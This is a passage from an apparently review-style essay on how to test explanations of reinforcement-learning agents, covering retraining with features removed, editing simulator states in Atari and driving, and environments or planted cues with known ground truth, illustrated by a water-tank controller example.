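A handwritten 7, for instance, contains a stroke that looks like a 1. ROAR deletes this stroke from pictures of a 1, where it supports the prediction, but leaves it in pictures of a 7, where it counts against the prediction. The retrained network can then learn to treat the stroke as evidence of a 7. Cai and colleagues prove that removal can make features shared between classes more informative than before.

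They propose two changes to the order in which features are removed. One is to remove features by the absolute value of their importance scores. The other is to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, so that a good explanation leads to high accuracy. They also replace full retraining with a short round of further training for the original network. The version that needs the least computation trains only the last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth as many passes, so it is about 100 times faster. It also stays closer to the network being explained, because the hidden layers don't change.

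The order of removal reversed the results for handwritten digits, here with 90% of the pixels replaced:

| Test | Good score | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Low | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Keep top features, retrain fully | High | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Keep top features, retrain last layer | High | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
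| Remove by absolute value, retrain last layer | Low | 32.9 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 11.4 |

Integrated gradients is the worst method in the first row and the best in the other three.

Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top features, and found that this hardly distinguished one explainer from another. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed methods that keep the sign of an attribution with methods that discard it, and that this made ROAR look better at distinguishing explainers than it was.

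Signs probably explain only part of the difference in scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the three basic explanations, which removes the minus signs, the scores rose from below random to slightly above it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad still scored far higher. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image, so the bias towards compact masks may account for some of the remaining gap.

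Cai and colleagues' way of judging their tests is also somewhat circular. They expect integrated gradients to perform best on theoretical grounds, and they count it as evidence for the new tests when it does. But on SwinT, a larger network of a different design, integrated gradients did no better than random under the new tests, and they blamed the explainer. Their reasons are plausible. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², for example, integrated gradients gives both features zero credit at the point (1, 1) when the baseline is (0, 0), although the output depends on both. But if they trust the tests over the theory when the two disagree, they can't use agreement with the theory to validate the tests.

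### Retraining imitators on part of a demonstration

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards, so the tester has a fixed dataset to alter, as with images. In *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) removed whole frames, together with the expert's actions, rather than features within a frame, and then retrained. This shows which parts of the recordings matter for training, but it doesn't explain individual decisions.

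Their method, R2RISE, combines ROAR with the random masks of RISE. For each of two Atari games, Breakout and BeamRider, they recorded 20 runs of 1,000 steps by a trained agent and cut each run into 100 snippets of ten frames. They then did the following:

1. Remove a random 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the snippets.
2. Train a new policy from scratch on what remains.
3. Let the policy play 20 times and average the returns.
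4. Add this average to the score of every snippet that was kept.

They planned 100 masks for each of the five fractions and each of five random seeds, or 2,500 policies for one imitation method on one game. They applied this procedure to two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning trains a policy directly to predict the expert's action in each state. GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning) trains a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

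To check the maps, Zheng and colleagues trained policies on only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring frames. In BeamRider, policies trained on the highest-scoring frames always got higher returns, with a small margin when there was little data and a larger one when there was more. In Breakout, their returns were much higher until the data exceeded about 60% of the recordings, after which the results fluctuated. The highest-scoring frames tended to show enemy craft being destroyed in BeamRider and the ball rebounding in Breakout.

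Returns from actual play include the consequences of a policy's mistakes, but each mask had only one training run. Averaging over the 20 games evens out luck in playing but not in training, so part of a snippet's score may come from lucky initial weights. Zheng and colleagues mention this weakness and add that the method is impractical for any policy that takes days to train.

The two imitation methods produced similar maps. GAIL also learned about as well from frames selected using behavioural cloning as from frames selected using GAIL itself, and better than from random frames. This is convenient because behavioural cloning is much quicker to train. The results also suggest that the map describes the recordings more than either policy.

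### When the agent collects its own data

ROAR masks each image in a dataset according to an explanation of the original network. A reinforcement-learning agent has no fixed dataset, so it would need a new mask at every step of training. The original policy and its explainer would have to run alongside the new policy, often in states that the original never visited. The masks might also reveal what the original policy was attending to. Removing the same inputs in every state is simpler, but it tests an overall ranking of inputs instead of explanations of single decisions.

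Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, removed inputs and retrained policies for a simulated four-legged robot. The full policies received 64 inputs of nine types, which they ranked by integrated gradients, ignoring signs. Joint angles, body orientation and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total importance. New policies trained with only the important types (two to four, depending on the skill) achieved on average 94.7% of the full policy's performance in recovering balance, 99.1% in trotting and 93.7% in bounding. With only the five less important types, the robot trotted at 11.7% and bounded at 5.9% of the full policy's speed.

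The policies with fewer inputs differed from the full policies in their starting poses as well as their inputs. They began training episodes in poses that Yu and colleagues had designed for each skill, while the full policies began in random poses. Some of the good performance may come from the designed poses.

A small drop in performance after retraining does not mean that the original policy ignored the removed inputs. For example, foot positions can be calculated from joint angles, so a policy retrained without the foot positions can learn to compute them.

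Training runs also vary much more for policies than for image classifiers. Hooker and colleagues' five networks on randomly masked ImageNet differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. In balance recovery, Yu and colleagues selected one policy that had learned without the important inputs. It performed about as well as the others, but training without those inputs succeeded much less often. The best run would have suggested that the inputs were dispensable, while a typical run might have suggested that they were needed, so reporting only one of these runs does not measure the effect of removing the inputs.

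A policy retrained without a feature visits different states from the original policy, so it learns from different data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect for individual training samples in *RL-IF*. A sample changes the network's weights, and the changed policy then collects different samples. They removed sets of samples, retrained policies for two simulated walking robots with freshly collected data, and compared the measured effects with two estimates, one that ignored the change in data collection and one that included it. The rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.191 and 0.192 respectively for one robot, and 0.218 with both estimates for the other.

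So the change in data hardly mattered there. But the comparison covered only two rounds of training, and with correlations near 0.2, both estimates missed most of the variation. Removing a sensor for the whole of training is a far larger change than dropping some samples, so its effect on the data may not be negligible.

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) reduces the computation needed for retraining by using a single network for all subsets of features. At the start of each training episode, it draws a random subset, sets the other features to zero, and gives the network an input indicating which features are present. FastSVERL's network is trained to predict the original policy's actions, but this one is trained to earn rewards, so it may find a way of doing the task that the original policy never used.

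Gajcin and Dusparic use that difference to test whether a policy relies on a correlation that may not always hold. They run the policy in situations where the correlation is broken. If it fails, the situation may just be too hard. But if a policy trained without some of the features succeeds in the same situation, it was not too hard, and the original policy's use of those features is a likely cause of its failure.

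### The tank after retraining

The tank shows how far a retrained policy can depart from the original. Suppose the measured inflow d and the unmeasured inflow w are constant within an episode but vary between episodes, with averages of 1 and 0. (If they were always 1 and 0.1, and every episode began at the set level, a new policy could simply release 1.1 at every step, like the stuck valve, and neither reading would be needed.)

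Take away the inflow reading and train a policy that remembers its last level reading and its last action. Rearranging the tank's equation gives

d + w = x(t) − x(t−1) + u(t−1)

so the policy can work out the total inflow, including the part without a gauge. It then releases u(t) = x(t) + d + w, which brings the deviation to zero at the next step.

In the familiar episode, d is 1, w is 0.1 and the water starts at the set level. The policy has no history at the first step, so it releases the average inflow, 1.0, and the level rises to 0.1. It then calculates a total inflow of 0.1 − 0 + 1.0 = 1.1 and releases 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2. From then on the water stays at the set level, whereas with the original controller it settles at 0.2.

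If we instead remove the level reading, the policy still observes d but cannot infer w, even with memory, because neither the inflow readings nor its own actions contain information about w. Its best option is to assume that w equals its average, zero, and release d. The level then rises by 0.1 at every step.

| Controller | Readings | Deviation after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
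| Original | Level and inflow | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Retrained, with memory | Level and inflow | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, with memory | Level only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, with memory | Inflow only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In an episode with an unusual inflow, the inflow reading would help the retrained policy only at the first step. Under ROAR, the level therefore counts as essential and the inflow as dispensable. But at the settled level, the inflow reading contributes 1.0 of the original controller's outflow of 1.1. ROAR would thus give a poor score to an explanation that correctly ranks the inflow first and a good score to one that ranks the level first.

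Even the finding about the task depends on the design of the new policy. A linear policy without memory, u = kx + c, settles at a deviation of (d + w − c)/k, and the level is stable only if k is between 0 and 2. If c equals the average inflow of 1, any stable k leaves the level more than 0.3 too high in an episode where d is 1.5 and w is 0.1, so the inflow reading is valuable to policies of this kind.

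### What the task needs

Retraining therefore tests whether a policy of a given design, trained in a given way, can do the task without these inputs. If no policy can do the task without an input, then any policy that does the task must be using it. The original controller keeps the level within bounds whatever w is, so it must be using the level reading. This supports Hooker and colleagues' view that a fall in accuracy is meaningful, provided that the retraining itself has not failed, as it often did for the robot's balance recovery. When performance does not fall, retraining does not show which inputs the original policy uses.

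Retraining without a feature tests whether the task requires it, which is often what a machine's designer needs to know. Yu and colleagues wanted to know which sensors a walking robot could do without, and they planned to train new policies anyway. An engineer could also leave the flow gauge off a new tank if its controller will have a memory. But the retraining result would not justify disconnecting the gauge from the old controller, which may still rely on it.

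## Changing the simulator's state to test a saliency claim

An engineer can test whether the original controller responds to the water level by adding water to the tank without changing the controller or its gauges. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied the same idea to saliency maps. They changed the state of two Atari-style games and checked whether the maps changed as people's interpretations of them implied they would.

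### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues first reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

In one of the three, saliency maps for Ms Pac-Man had suggested that the agent was memorising positions, so the researchers added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its old moves.

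Some of the other claims could not be tested as written. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this. Atrey and colleagues recommend a template instead:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

A popular claim about Breakout fits the template well. In the game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, so it aims the ball there. Moving the tunnel could show that this claim is false, because the highlight should follow the tunnel if the agent recognises tunnels.

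### Editing the game instead of the picture

A game stores a state, such as the positions of its objects and the score. A fixed drawing routine turns the state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into action scores. A mask alters the pixels after they are drawn, so the result may not match any state of the game. If the experimenter edits the state instead, the same routine draws the new frame.

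Editing the state also keeps related inputs consistent. If the tank had two level gauges, setting one reading to zero would make them disagree, whereas adding water would raise both. (The added water would not show which gauge the controller uses.)

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention:

| Intervention | Changes pixels | Changes game state | Changes the concept of interest | Example |
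|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the brick wall |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

A fat-hand intervention changes too much at once, so the experimenter can't tell which change had the effect. Whether an intervention preserves a concept depends on how the concept is defined. For example, mirroring the wall preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the right".

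The original Atari games are difficult to edit because the standard research version provides only the screen and a small block of memory (*ToyBox*, 2018). The same paper presents a set of re-implemented games with adjustable states. *Toybox* (2019) reports that agents trained with three algorithms performed similarly on three of these games and on the originals.

State editing avoids grey squares and blurred patches, but the input can still be off-distribution, because the game can draw frames that can't be reached by playing it. For example, one of Atrey and colleagues' edits starts the score at 3,000 and makes it fall, which presumably never happened in training. Gajcin and Dusparic even choose edits that lead to rarely visited states, because the correlations an agent has learned are most likely to break there.

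### Bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. They made three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, the blurring-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency maps, which are made by covering a whole object with the background colour.

#### The tunnel in Breakout

They shifted the wall and its tunnel sideways. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. They concluded that the highlight depends heavily on location, and that a tunnel is not enough to produce it.

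#### The score in Amidar

The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to appear at the same point. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. Reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time changed little.

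They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random value every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

In the main text, the researchers call the object-saliency correlations insignificant for all but one change, but their appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. I would not put much weight on either. The p-values match what about 1,000 independent observations would give, but successive steps of a game are not independent. After an early death, the researchers also froze the reward and set the saliency to zero, which could create a correlation by itself. It is safer to conclude that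 the relationship is weak, since even a correlation of 0.286 accounts for only about 8% of the variance.

#### Enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid them. To test this, Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. With object saliency, the correlations between distance and saliency after these moves were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

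The main text reports no correlation for the blurring maps either, but the appendix shows that closer enemies were more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant correlation in that direction, and it was weaker, at −0.126. Distance was therefore probably not the main cause of the pattern seen in ordinary play.

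This experiment was fairly small, with about 110 to 160 observations for most of the enemies, judging by the published figures. That is enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 but often not one of 0.15. Moving an enemy also changes its position on the screen, and position alone had affected the saliency maps in Breakout.

### When the concept is wrong and the map is right

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish explanations. Their experiments support caution in interpreting the maps, but are weaker evidence that the maps themselves are unfaithful.

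Suppose the Breakout network responds to gaps on the right of the wall and has no general representation of a tunnel. A faithful map would then fade when the tunnel moved left. To tell this apart from a faulty map, one would also have to check what the agent does:

| | Agent aims at the moved tunnel | Agent does not aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight follows the tunnel | The claim survives | The map is misleading |
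| Highlight does not follow | The map misses something | The concept was wrong, and the map may be right |

The Breakout study measured only the highlight, so its result could belong in either cell of the bottom row. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's concepts may differ from the game's.

In Amidar, the maps highlighted the score and altering the score reduced the reward, which is evidence for the maps. The steady saliency is not evidence against them. Reversing the sign at the road-sign vehicle's second junction sends agent A, which uses only the direction, off the map and lowers its return from 9 to −1. Covering the direction still lowers the probability of the agent's chosen turn from 1 to 0.5, so a faithful map of its behaviour should give the original and reversed signs the same saliency.

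In the tank example, a correct attribution can fail this kind of test. Suppose the rim is 2 above the set level, and someone claims that the controller has learned to recognise the danger of overflowing. If so, the level should matter more near the rim. An engineer adds water to raise the level from 0.2 to 1.8, but the slope for the level stays at 0.5. The slope correctly describes the controller, which has no special response to danger, so the claim is wrong. Contributions measured from zero are also correct for this controller, but they would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and so appear to confirm the claim.

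### Later tests of behaviour

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that a trained Pong agent could not catch the ball once they hid the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball, so the agent had learned to use the position of the opponent's paddle to place its own. Saliency maps of the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play, but they could not show how the agent was using the opponent's paddle.

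Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, edit the memory of the original Atari games instead of rebuilding them. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one version of Pong, the opponent freezes whenever the ball moves towards the agent. Everything stays on the screen, but the opponent's position is no longer a reliable clue to the ball's position.

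Blüml and colleagues concentrated on simplifications to avoid edits that just made the games harder. They asked people to play 15 games and one variation of each, and people scored higher on 13 of the variations. The agents mostly did much worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost over half its performance on 10. However, the researchers had picked variations on which most agents did badly, so these figures don't show how common such failures are. A change that makes a game easier for people can also make it unfamiliar to a network, so a lower score does not prove that the agent was using a shortcut.

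Saliency has sometimes matched behaviour well. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of each object in Breakout. The bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the bricks' colour almost destroyed the performance of the DQN and QR-DQN agents but hardly affected the others. Changing the colour of the score and wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents.

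They also built a version of Pong with two balls. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one that had been more salient, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. These results are encouraging, but they are averages over many states, so a map of one decision could still be wrong.

### Removing one road user at a time

The largest recent test of this kind is in driving. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied PlanT 2.0, a network that plans a speed and a path from a list of nearby road users. They tested its attention weights, the numbers that set how much information from each road user enters the plan. People often treat these weights as measures of importance.

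In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each road user in turn and recomputed the plan. They counted a road user as relevant if its removal changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They chose these high thresholds to exclude 99% of the changes caused by merely reordering the list of road users.

They compared three ways of combining the weights. The results for the sum over all layers, at its best settings for recall and for precision, were:

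| Scene | Relevant road users found, when there was one | Found, when there were two | Share of single picks that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention tended to pick the vehicle directly ahead. In one scene, it picked a car that was leaving the junction and missed one crossing the planned path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this is because the network was trained to imitate a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle ahead.

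Removing a road user is a natural edit here, because a list with one fewer car is still an ordinary input. But removing one road user at a time misses those that are redundant. If three pedestrians cross together and any one of them would be enough to stop the car, removing one doesn't change the plan. Some of attention's apparent mistakes may therefore be correct. The test is also open-loop, because it compares plans without executing them. Any explainer that ranked road users by the same removal measure would get a perfect score.

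Some newer driving models also produce explanations of their plans in words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports an experiment that removed objects from the scenes given to three such models. The new explanations no longer mentioned the removed objects, but the planned path did not always match the manoeuvre in the explanation. An explanation can therefore change correctly when the scene is edited and still be wrong about the planned action.

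### Predictions written down before the edit

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested claims about an agent's predictions rather than its behaviour. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They added and removed diamonds and pickaxes in stored states, excluding states in which the agent could make the pickaxe itself, since a diamond would be valuable there even without an added pickaxe. They predicted that the estimated return would be highest when both a diamond and a pickaxe were present. This held in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from a random ordering of the four combinations.

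This tests a hypothesis without using a saliency map, but it shows how to test a claim about two features together, which a map with one number per feature cannot express. It does not establish how the agent behaves, and the same agent collected a diamond in only 35% of its episodes.

### What state editing requires

The experimenter needs a simulator that can restore a situation exactly and then change one thing. Restoring it exactly can require saving more than positions. The simulator described in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) also saves velocities, contacts between objects and how long each contact has lasted, because many of its tasks count as solved only after sustained contact.

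Without such a simulator, researchers can edit recorded images. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for driving by removing objects and filling in the background. A neural network can also generate the altered frame, but the result may not be a possible state. Saulières describes one generated frame that was meant to explain a Ms Pac-Man agent's move to the left, but Ms Pac-Man did not appear in it.

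Someone also has to think of each hypothesis to test. Atrey and colleagues got theirs by watching episodes and noting unusual or popular behaviours, so they would not have tested a shortcut that nobody suspected. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez avoid this by removing every road user, one at a time, but that only works when the input is already a list of objects.

Policies with memory are a further problem, and Atrey and colleagues warn against repeated interventions on them. The retrained tank controller shows why, because it calculates the inflow from its last level reading and last action. Suppose the water is at the set level, the total inflow is 1.1 and an engineer suddenly adds 0.4. The controller treats the added water as part of a continuing inflow, which it calculates as 0.4 − 0 + 1.1 = 1.5. It then releases 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, which leaves the water 0.4 too low.

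If the controller's memory had matched the new level, it would have released 1.5 and returned the water to the set level. The edit therefore doubles the apparent response to the level, from 0.4 to 0.8. For this controller, the engineer could also correct the remembered reading. A recurrent network may store its memory in hundreds of numbers that nobody can interpret, so it is safer to start a new episode in the edited state and let the memory build up.

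## Environments and policies with known causes

A simulator edit usually tests one claim about one concept. To score a whole ranking of features, a tester needs a list of the features that should rank highest. Some researchers derive this list from the rules of the task or from how they built the policy, and others ask human experts.

### Worlds with computable answers

In a small enough world, a tester can work out the best action in every state and see which features it depends on. Gajcin and Dusparic built two such worlds to test ReCCoVER. One is a version of the Taxi task on a five-by-five grid. The agent observes the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location, the destination and a description of the passenger. The description usually indicates the destination, but the agent always observes the destination directly, so a good policy never needs the description.

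In the other environment, the agent drives a car that must pass a traffic light and reach a goal without hitting the vehicle ahead. At a red light, the agent only needs the light's colour to decide to wait, but at a green light it also needs the position of the vehicle ahead. The ground truth therefore has to list the relevant features for each state.

An answer key can also be ambiguous. At the road-sign vehicle's first junction, both turns lead to the same return, so an optimal policy can either follow the sign there or ignore it.

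Larger worlds usually have no key, because nobody can compute the best policy. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by choosing the best policy first. They generate a random neural network, treat its output as the correct action in each state, and reward the agent for coming close to it. If e is the average error over the components of the action, the reward at each step is

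max(0, 1 − 4e)

Always choosing the middle of the range gives an average error of about 0.25, which earns almost no reward. Another fixed function determines the next state. The standard version has eight state features and four action components, all between 0 and 1. The designer can change the number of each, the depth of the network, or how often the reward arrives.

Pleiss and colleagues use these environments to compare training algorithms and do not score explanations, but the environments would work well for that too. The correct policy is a network with known weights, so a tester can compute its slopes in any state. The agent also observes how many steps have passed, but the correct action never depends on this, so an explanation of the correct policy is wrong if it gives the step count any credit. Masking also does less harm than usual. Episodes start at points spread evenly over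 the whole range of states, so replacing a state feature with any value from 0 to 1 produces a state where an episode could have started.

Closed-loop tests would benefit less. In the standard version, the correct action earns the same reward in every state, so an otherwise perfect agent that takes one wrong action loses at most one step's reward. In driving, by contrast, a mistake can make every later decision harder.

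A trained agent's actions may also be close to the correct policy's but respond differently to changes in the state. The altered tank controller's outflow is always within 0.1 of the original's, but near the settled level it changes in the opposite direction when the water rises. An agent in a synthetic environment could likewise earn high rewards with the wrong slopes. A tester who wants certainty can run the known network as the policy and explain that instead of a trained agent.

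In control tasks, explanations can be checked against known physics, as da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) do for CartPole and LunarLander in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Alongside the agent, they train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They measure a feature's importance by the average absolute gradient of the predicted next state with respect to that feature. Pole angle ranked first in CartPole and horizontal position ranked first in LunarLander, which they consider consistent with domain knowledge.

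However, this method explains the environment rather than the agent. In the tank, the next level is x + d + w − u, so its slopes with respect to x and d are both 1 for the original controller, the altered one, and the valve stuck at 1.1, which ignores both readings. da Costa Cunha and colleagues say that the LunarLander ranking reflects the horizontal positioning needed for landing, but their network predicts motion and receives no information about the goal. Horizontal position may score highly only because the lander's next position is close to its present one.

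Their published scores don't resolve this. Between similar states, the importance values varied 96% less than random attributions in CartPole and 68% less in LunarLander, but a constant explanation wouldn't vary at all. The predicted next states correlated with the real ones at 0.9997 and 0.994, which suggests a good model of the physics, but the correlations could be just as high for an agent that chose its actions for different reasons.

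Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, include the agent's action in the causal graphs that they score. They fit regression trees to recorded play and estimate how much one quantity changes when another changes and the rest stay fixed. If at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign, they draw an arrow between the two quantities. They then test whether the features with arrows into the action are enough to predict it:

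| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test used only states in which the graph has an arrow into the action, so it left out states where the graph gives no explanation of the agent's choice.

In the strategy game MicroRTS, the rules determine some of the graph's arrows, so a tester could check those directly. For example, a barracks produces Light, Heavy and Ranged units, and the published graph has an arrow from barracks to Light units. Zhang and colleagues do not count how many arrows agree with the rules, and they compare their method with two older ones on speed but not on the accuracy of the graphs. They also say the graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour, not to recover its internal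 reasoning, so even a perfect match with the rules would show only that the graph describes the game correctly.

### A correct explanation that fails the test

As with the hint pixels, a key based on the task gives wrong marks when the agent uses a correlate of the true cause. Suppose the tank's inflow comes from a pump with a speed display, c, and that the display always equalled the inflow d during training. A second controller has learned

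u = 0.5x + 1.0c

and ignores the flow gauge. In every logged state, it releases exactly as much water as the original controller.

Only the inflow affects the water, so the key lists the gauge as relevant and the display as irrelevant. But this controller uses only the display, so a correct explanation gives the display 1.0 and the gauge 0. That explanation fails the test, while one with the scores reversed passes.

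Beylier and colleagues found a case of this in their two-ball Pong. In one version, the second ball earned no reward, so an answer key based on the task would count any saliency on it as an error. The agents' maps still highlighted it to some extent, and in the choice trials the agents sometimes went for it. The maps seem to have correctly reflected a useless habit that the agents had learned.

An agent may also have two legitimate sources of information and prefer one. Beylier and colleagues studied a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. The buttons never moved, so the agent could find them from its joint angles. Saliency was higher on the joint angles than on the camera image. The researchers then trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random, so that joint angles were no longer enough to find them.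 Saliency on the buttons rose significantly.

That is the change one would expect from a faithful map. But the new agents hardly learned the task, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the originals, so the difference in skill may account for some of the rise in saliency.

### Policies with readable rules

The surest way to know what a policy uses is to write it. The original tank controller uses the flow gauge because its formula contains the term 1.0d. A tester can run most masking methods unchanged on such a controller, but a method that needs a network's internal gradients requires a network built to compute the same formula.

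Programs and decision trees can express more complicated policies that people can still read. Researchers often extract a tree from a trained network by fitting it to the network's actions. The tree's rules are then ground truth for the tree, but not necessarily for the network. In Zhang and colleagues' CartPole test, the decision tree predicted a different action from the agent's in about 6% of states. Even a tree and a network that always choose the same action may use different features, as the two tank controllers do. Testers can avoid this problem by using the tree itself as the policy to be explained.

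To read the key from a tree, the tester should check which input changes alter the action instead of listing the features on the path. Suppose a tree that controls the on/off valve first checks whether the inflow is above 0.5, and then, on both branches, opens the valve if the water is above the set level. The inflow is on every path through the tree but never affects the action.

Exact Shapley values can also serve as ground truth. Beechey and Şimşek can compute them for behaviour, prediction and outcome in the 53-state version of Mastermind, and for behaviour and prediction in some larger domains. They used these values to test whether explanations stay accurate while an agent is still learning. They trained the explanation networks alongside the agent, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates for each policy update. With one or two updates, the error rose sharply when the agent's returns rose, presumably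 because the explanations still described an earlier policy. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

This key shows whether a network has estimated the Shapley values correctly, but even correct values can misrepresent the policy, as they did for the road-sign vehicle's Agent A. Suppose the tank's inflow is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability at each step, and the pump display still matches it. When the gauge and the display both read 1.5, their exact conditional Shapley values for the second controller are 0.25 each, although the controller uses only the display.

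In the largest Mastermind game, where exact values are infeasible to compute, Beechey and Şimşek inspected one board. The most recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, received most of the credit, and the empty rows received none. A sensible player would agree, so the explanation is plausible, but it could still be wrong about the agent.

### Policies trained to use a planted cue

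Nobody can read a trained network's rules, but a researcher can control how useful each input is during training. Gajcin and Dusparic wanted a taxi agent that relied on the description of the passenger, so they replaced the destination with random values throughout training, and the agent had to infer the destination from the description. They also randomised the colour of the traffic light in a driving task, which produced an agent that simply followed the vehicle ahead.

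They then tested the agents in states where these correlations no longer held. ReCCoVER flagged four of the taxi agent's 16 critical states. In all four, the passenger was aboard and the taxi had reached one of the four destinations. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination does not matter yet. Of the driving agent's two critical states, it flagged the one at the traffic light, where the vehicle ahead could drive through on red, but not the one a step from the goal. The flags matched the planted cues in all 18 states. After the researchers retrained the agents to use the features ReCCoVER recommended, it flagged no states.

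This is stronger evidence than a plausible saliency map, because the researchers knew both what each agent relied on and where it mattered. However, getting all 18 answers right was easier than it may sound. ReCCoVER compares the agent with policies that use other sets of features, and Gajcin and Dusparic supplied only four of the 32 possible sets for the taxi and three for the driver, each time including the set that solved the problem. They also didn't produce saliency maps or Shapley values for the same agents, which would have shown whether those methods rank the planted cue first.

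da Costa Cunha and colleagues planted cues by adding inputs. They gave a CartPole agent eight extra numbers that encoded the best action during training, then replaced them with noise. A second agent received only the four ordinary inputs. The agents tried to balance three kinds of pole, with these average returns:

| Pole | Extra inputs, cue intact | Extra inputs, noise | Ordinary inputs only, before and after |
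|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500, 500 |
| Long | 460 | 23 | 487, 487 |
| Heavy | 490 | 14 | 346, 347 |

The collapse leaves little doubt that the first agent's actions depended on the extra inputs, but it doesn't show which of the eight mattered. Because the inputs carried overlapping information, deleting one at a time might have little effect. A fair benchmark would therefore score them as a group.

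The researchers also published importance charts for both agents. The first agent's chart spread importance over both kinds of input, which is consistent with the collapse. The second agent's chart assigned importance only to the ordinary inputs, but no other result was possible because that agent had no other inputs. A better control would be an agent that receives all 12 inputs but has learned to ignore eight of them.

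Planting a cue does not guarantee that an agent will use it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents learned to choose tools. A superficial cue appeared in some of the training prompts, and a set share of those examples used the search tool. When the share was 80% or more, the agents learned to search on maths tasks where the cue appeared. At 70% or less, this habit largely disappeared. The paper leaves open whether other cues have a similar threshold.

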